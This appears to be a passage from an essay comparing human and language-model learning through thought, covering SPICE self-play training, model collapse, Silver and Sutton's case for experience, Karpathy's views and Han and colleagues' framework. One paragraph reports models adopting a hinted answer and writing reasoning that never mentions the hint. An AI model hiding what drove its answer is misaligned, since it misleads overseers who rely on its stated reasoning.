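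People's contribution to such a system is easy to overlook. In the 1980s a program called EURISKO rewrote its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues note that its success depended heavily on a user who discarded unproductive rules.

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, trained a model at Meta to ask better questions. In one role, the model reads a document and writes a question whose answer is in it. In the other role, it tries to answer the question without seeing the document. If a share *p* of the attempts are right, the question earns the reward

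*r* = exp[ −(*p*(1 − *p*) − 0.25)² / 0.02 ].

The model's reward for writing a question is highest when half of the attempts to answer it succeed. With eight attempts, the reward is 1 if four are right, 0.37 if one is, and 0.04 if none are. The model therefore has to write harder questions as it gets better at answering them. Early in training, when given a passage about the solar system, it asked for the diameter of the Moon, which the passage stated. Later it described an alien moon that exactly covers its star during an eclipse, and asked how far away the star must be.

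During training, the questions became harder for an earlier version of the model, whose success rate fell from 55% to 35%. But difficulty is only part of what makes a question good. If a document records that a coin landed heads, a question about the toss would earn nearly the highest reward indefinitely because the model could only guess, yet the model would learn nothing useful from it. The researchers asked children about a grain of rice because the question bears on what children understand about matter.

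### Different stores of knowledge

When people learn by thinking, they often move information from one mental store to another. Someone who imagines pouring a drink uses their experience of movement to answer a question in words, and the child who explained why the family checks its shoes turned a habit into a belief. A language model is a single network trained mostly on text, so it may have no second store to draw on.

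Han and colleagues link this difference to errors about physical events. People have stable expectations about how objects behave, which limit what events they can imagine. A language model works through an event in words and may lack such expectations, so two continuations of the same scenario can contradict each other.

Models can learn from more than text. In the interview with Patel, Karpathy noted that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can also learn from audio or video. Dreamer 4 practiced in a world that it had learned partly from video. However, a network trained on both video and text may not be able to use what it learned from the video when it answers in words. Watching someone pour is also different from pouring. People could no longer imagine the right tilt when they lay down, which suggests that their knowledge depended partly on their own bodies.

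Another reply is that a single network can hold some information in a more usable form than other information. Models could recognize the cure for an invented disease before they could name that cure, and GPT-5 could recall some stored facts only after reasoning. A model's context also works like a second store. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the context to working memory.

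Patel points out that one version of Llama 3 has only about 0.07 bits of storage in its weights for each token of training text, but uses 320 kilobytes of memory for each token in its context, roughly 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage rather than knowledge. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries less than 17 bits of information, so most of the 320 kilobytes must hold the results of processing the token. Still, the difference fits the finding that models use facts more flexibly when the facts are in context.

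The difference between what people and models have stored matters more for some human cases than for others. The case of the tilting cups is weak evidence about a model that has only read about cups. The driver who combined two facts about parking is a closer parallel, because a model can store both facts in a form it can put into words.

### Thinking and then looking

People also alternate thinking with observation. An experiment may isolate a few minutes of thought, but the participants have spent years observing, acting and being corrected by others, and they return to all of this afterwards. Han and colleagues point out that the knowledge people think with has already been tested against the world and by other people, and will be tested again. The experiments are evidence that people gain something from short periods of thought, but not that a person could keep improving for years without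 outside input.

Liu and colleagues' experiments with SPICE give an idea of how much outside material helps a model. They compared SPICE with R-Zero, in which a model writes its own questions without documents and has no answer key. The table gives average scores on 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Before training | R-Zero, without documents | SPICE, with documents |
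|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8% | 39.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7% | 20.3% | 25.2% |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5% | 29.9% | 32.4% |

All four models improved without documents, but improved more with them. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the researchers also tested SPICE without documents. During training, Qwen3-4B reached 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without them. About three fifths of its 8.1-point gain therefore did not require documents.

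The closed version may be harder to sustain. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier work on R-Zero found that its gains reversed after three or four rounds, while the accuracy of the answers it trained on fell from 79% to 63%. They attribute this to a buildup of false answers and to the model that writes the questions having no information that the model answering them lacks. The documents in SPICE address both problems, but Liu and colleagues stopped after 640 steps, so we can't tell from their experiment how long SPICE would keep improving.

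The documents supplied answers to check against and gave the model a greater variety of things to ask about, but it is also unclear how much each of these helped. Researchers could test this by letting a model use documents to write questions while hiding the answers the documents contain. The subject of the documents mattered too. With only mathematical documents, Qwen3-4B averaged 53.4% on the mathematics tests and 29.8% on the others, compared with 44.4% and 37.0% with only general ones.

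The 20,000 documents came from collections of web text, so the models may have seen some of them in pre-training. SPICE also used each document about four times on average. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from returning to old evidence, which also prevented most of the damage in the experiments on model collapse. In Lombrozo's terms, a document is testimony, so SPICE is more like a student who keeps consulting a book than a person who observes the world directly.

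David Silver, who helped develop AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who invented Dyna, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that training models on human writing is not enough. They suggest that a model trained on human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by testing their ideas against the world. They say a model that can't do this, however well it reasons, would become an "echo chamber" for what people already believe.

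Silver and Sutton want AI systems to act, observe what happens and learn from the consequences. Someone who eats a cake learns how it tastes, which an expert rating the recipe can only predict. Physics World reports that Silver illustrated the idea in a talk with a sped-up video of a baby picking up toys and putting them down. Thinking still has a place in their proposal. They suggest that a health assistant could predict how its advice will affect someone's sleep, use the prediction to plan, and correct it when the real data arrive. Dyna combines real and imagined experience in the same way.

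Silver and Sutton's argument for experience is strongest for claims about nature. Galileo found a problem in Aristotle's theory by thinking, but thinking did not show him that his own theory of 1590 was false. The argument is weaker for mathematics. Their own example, the program AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. The checker corrected AlphaProof's mistakes but provided no observations of the physical world. In mathematics, then, a model seems to need a reliable check more than it needs experience.

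### Learning to think from human text

Models also learned their ways of thinking partly from people, which could be an advantage. Karpathy told Patel that models pick up two separate things in pre-training, facts and general methods for solving problems. Human text contains proofs, corrections and arguments, so a model may learn in months methods that took people centuries to develop.

Su (2026) is more skeptical in *Human Simulation Computation*, arguing that because language is a product of thinking, a model that learns from language learns patterns that go along with thinking rather than the thinking itself. The paper is theoretical and does not test this claim, but Han and colleagues cite an experiment that gives it some support. When researchers included a suggested answer in a question, models often adopted it, then wrote out reasoning that seemed to explain the answer but never mentioned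 the suggestion.

People also make up explanations, as when they explained a preference for Greece that they had never expressed. And a model's written reasoning is sometimes more than imitation. In Prystawski and colleagues' experiment, relevant intermediate steps made predictions more accurate and irrelevant ones did not, so the content of the steps seems to have mattered.

Human examples may also limit what a model can discover. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) discusses a case that supports Sutton's view. AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go, began by learning from human games. AlphaZero beat it without ever seeing a human game. Karpathy replies that Go is a simple, closed environment, and that it is hard to see how to set up the same kind of learning in the messy real world.

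Sequoia Capital, an investor in Silver's company, reports in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company trains agents with no pre-training and no human data. If this works outside games, it will show that a machine can learn to think without human text, but not that human text holds other models back. The proofs that VP ≠ VNP are evidence that models trained on human text can go beyond it, at least where a program can check the result.

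People also learn much of how to think from others. A child who learns long division uses a method somebody else invented. People and models differ in how much they learn this way, since the child also has years of experience that did not come through words.

### The framework of Han and colleagues

In a November 2026 paper, Han and colleagues propose that four differences between models and people explain the failures of self-training. First, the same model produces and judges its answers, whereas people use partly separate processes for the two. Second, a model can train in a closed loop, whereas people keep observing the world. Third, a model simulates events in words, whereas people draw on perception and movement. Fourth, a model can use large amounts of computation on a problem, whereas people have to rely on shortcuts.

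The first contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because people can notice their own mistakes but often do not, like the people who criticized their own arguments only when they thought someone else had made them.

The paper reports no new experiments, but it makes five predictions. The table sets each beside the most relevant evidence from earlier work.

| Prediction | Earlier evidence |
|---|---|
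| Self-correction helps more with an outside check | Correct answers for as few as 1% of problems prevented one model's collapse |
| Without such a check, it helps more if a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones | Self-filtering helped with Sudoku but hardly at all with trivia |
| Reasoning helps more on tasks with more steps, if the steps can be checked | Lombrozo reports larger benefits on more complex problems, but without varying the checks |
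| Repeated self-training reduces variety, and outside data slow the loss | Keeping 10% of the original articles limited the damage in one experiment |
| Models do worse on a physical problem than on the same problem in symbols, and extra attempts do not close the gap | Chain of thought made no clear difference on the cup puzzle, but there was no symbolic version to compare |

Most of this evidence fits the framework, but it is not an independent test, because Han and colleagues knew about several of these results, including those on model collapse, and built the framework partly to explain them. They acknowledge that the predictions still need testing. Testing the prediction about physical problems would be the most informative, because less of the existing evidence bears on it.

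The second prediction also needs a correction. Han and colleagues say that a model's initial accuracy matters only insofar as it affects how well the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. But suppose a model starts with a share *p* of its answers right, then fixes a share *c* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *d* of its right ones. Its accuracy changes by

(1 − *p*)*c* − *p**d*.

If a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers (*c*) and changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones (*d*), it gains ten percentage points if it starts at 50% accuracy but loses two if it starts at 80%. The two models distinguish right answers from wrong ones equally well, but the second has more right answers to lose. A test of the prediction would therefore have to account for initial accuracy.

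### When the limits ease

Lombrozo, unlike Han and colleagues, predicts what will happen as machines overcome the limits of time and memory that make people think on demand. She expects thinking to play a different role for those machines than it does for people. She expects the same in narrow fields, where a machine can predict which questions will come up. A system with very reliable memory might recall an answer that a system with less reliable memory would have to work out again.

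So far the evidence is mixed. Training on written-out conclusions is a way of thinking ahead that lets models directly answer some questions that used to require reasoning. But developers have also used growing computing power to let models reason for longer before they answer. Working everything out in advance also soon becomes impractical, because 1,000 facts contain about 166 million groups of three, and a conclusion might depend on any of them.

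Some human limits may be useful. Karpathy told Patel that people are bad at memorizing, which forces them to look for general patterns. A model can memorize a random sequence after seeing it once or twice. He would like to remove much of what models remember and keep only what he calls the cognitive core, the part that solves problems. If he is right, a model with a better memory could be worse at some of the learning that people do by thinking.

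Karpathy also thinks that people learn from their successes differently from models. A person who solves a problem after several wrong turns reviews which steps helped. In reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer, a success makes every step more likely, including the wrong turns. This difference may not be permanent. On-Policy Self-Training, for example, compares the predictions of student and teacher copies of a model at every token, which gives the student more detailed guidance than a single score.

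Karpathy compares language models to ghosts rather than animals. A baby zebra can run within an hour of birth because evolution has already shaped its brain. Developers can't repeat evolution, so they use pre-training on human documents as a crude substitute, and the resulting model is a kind of imperfect replica of the documents' authors. He thinks further training might make models more like animals, or the two might stay different for good, like planes and birds.
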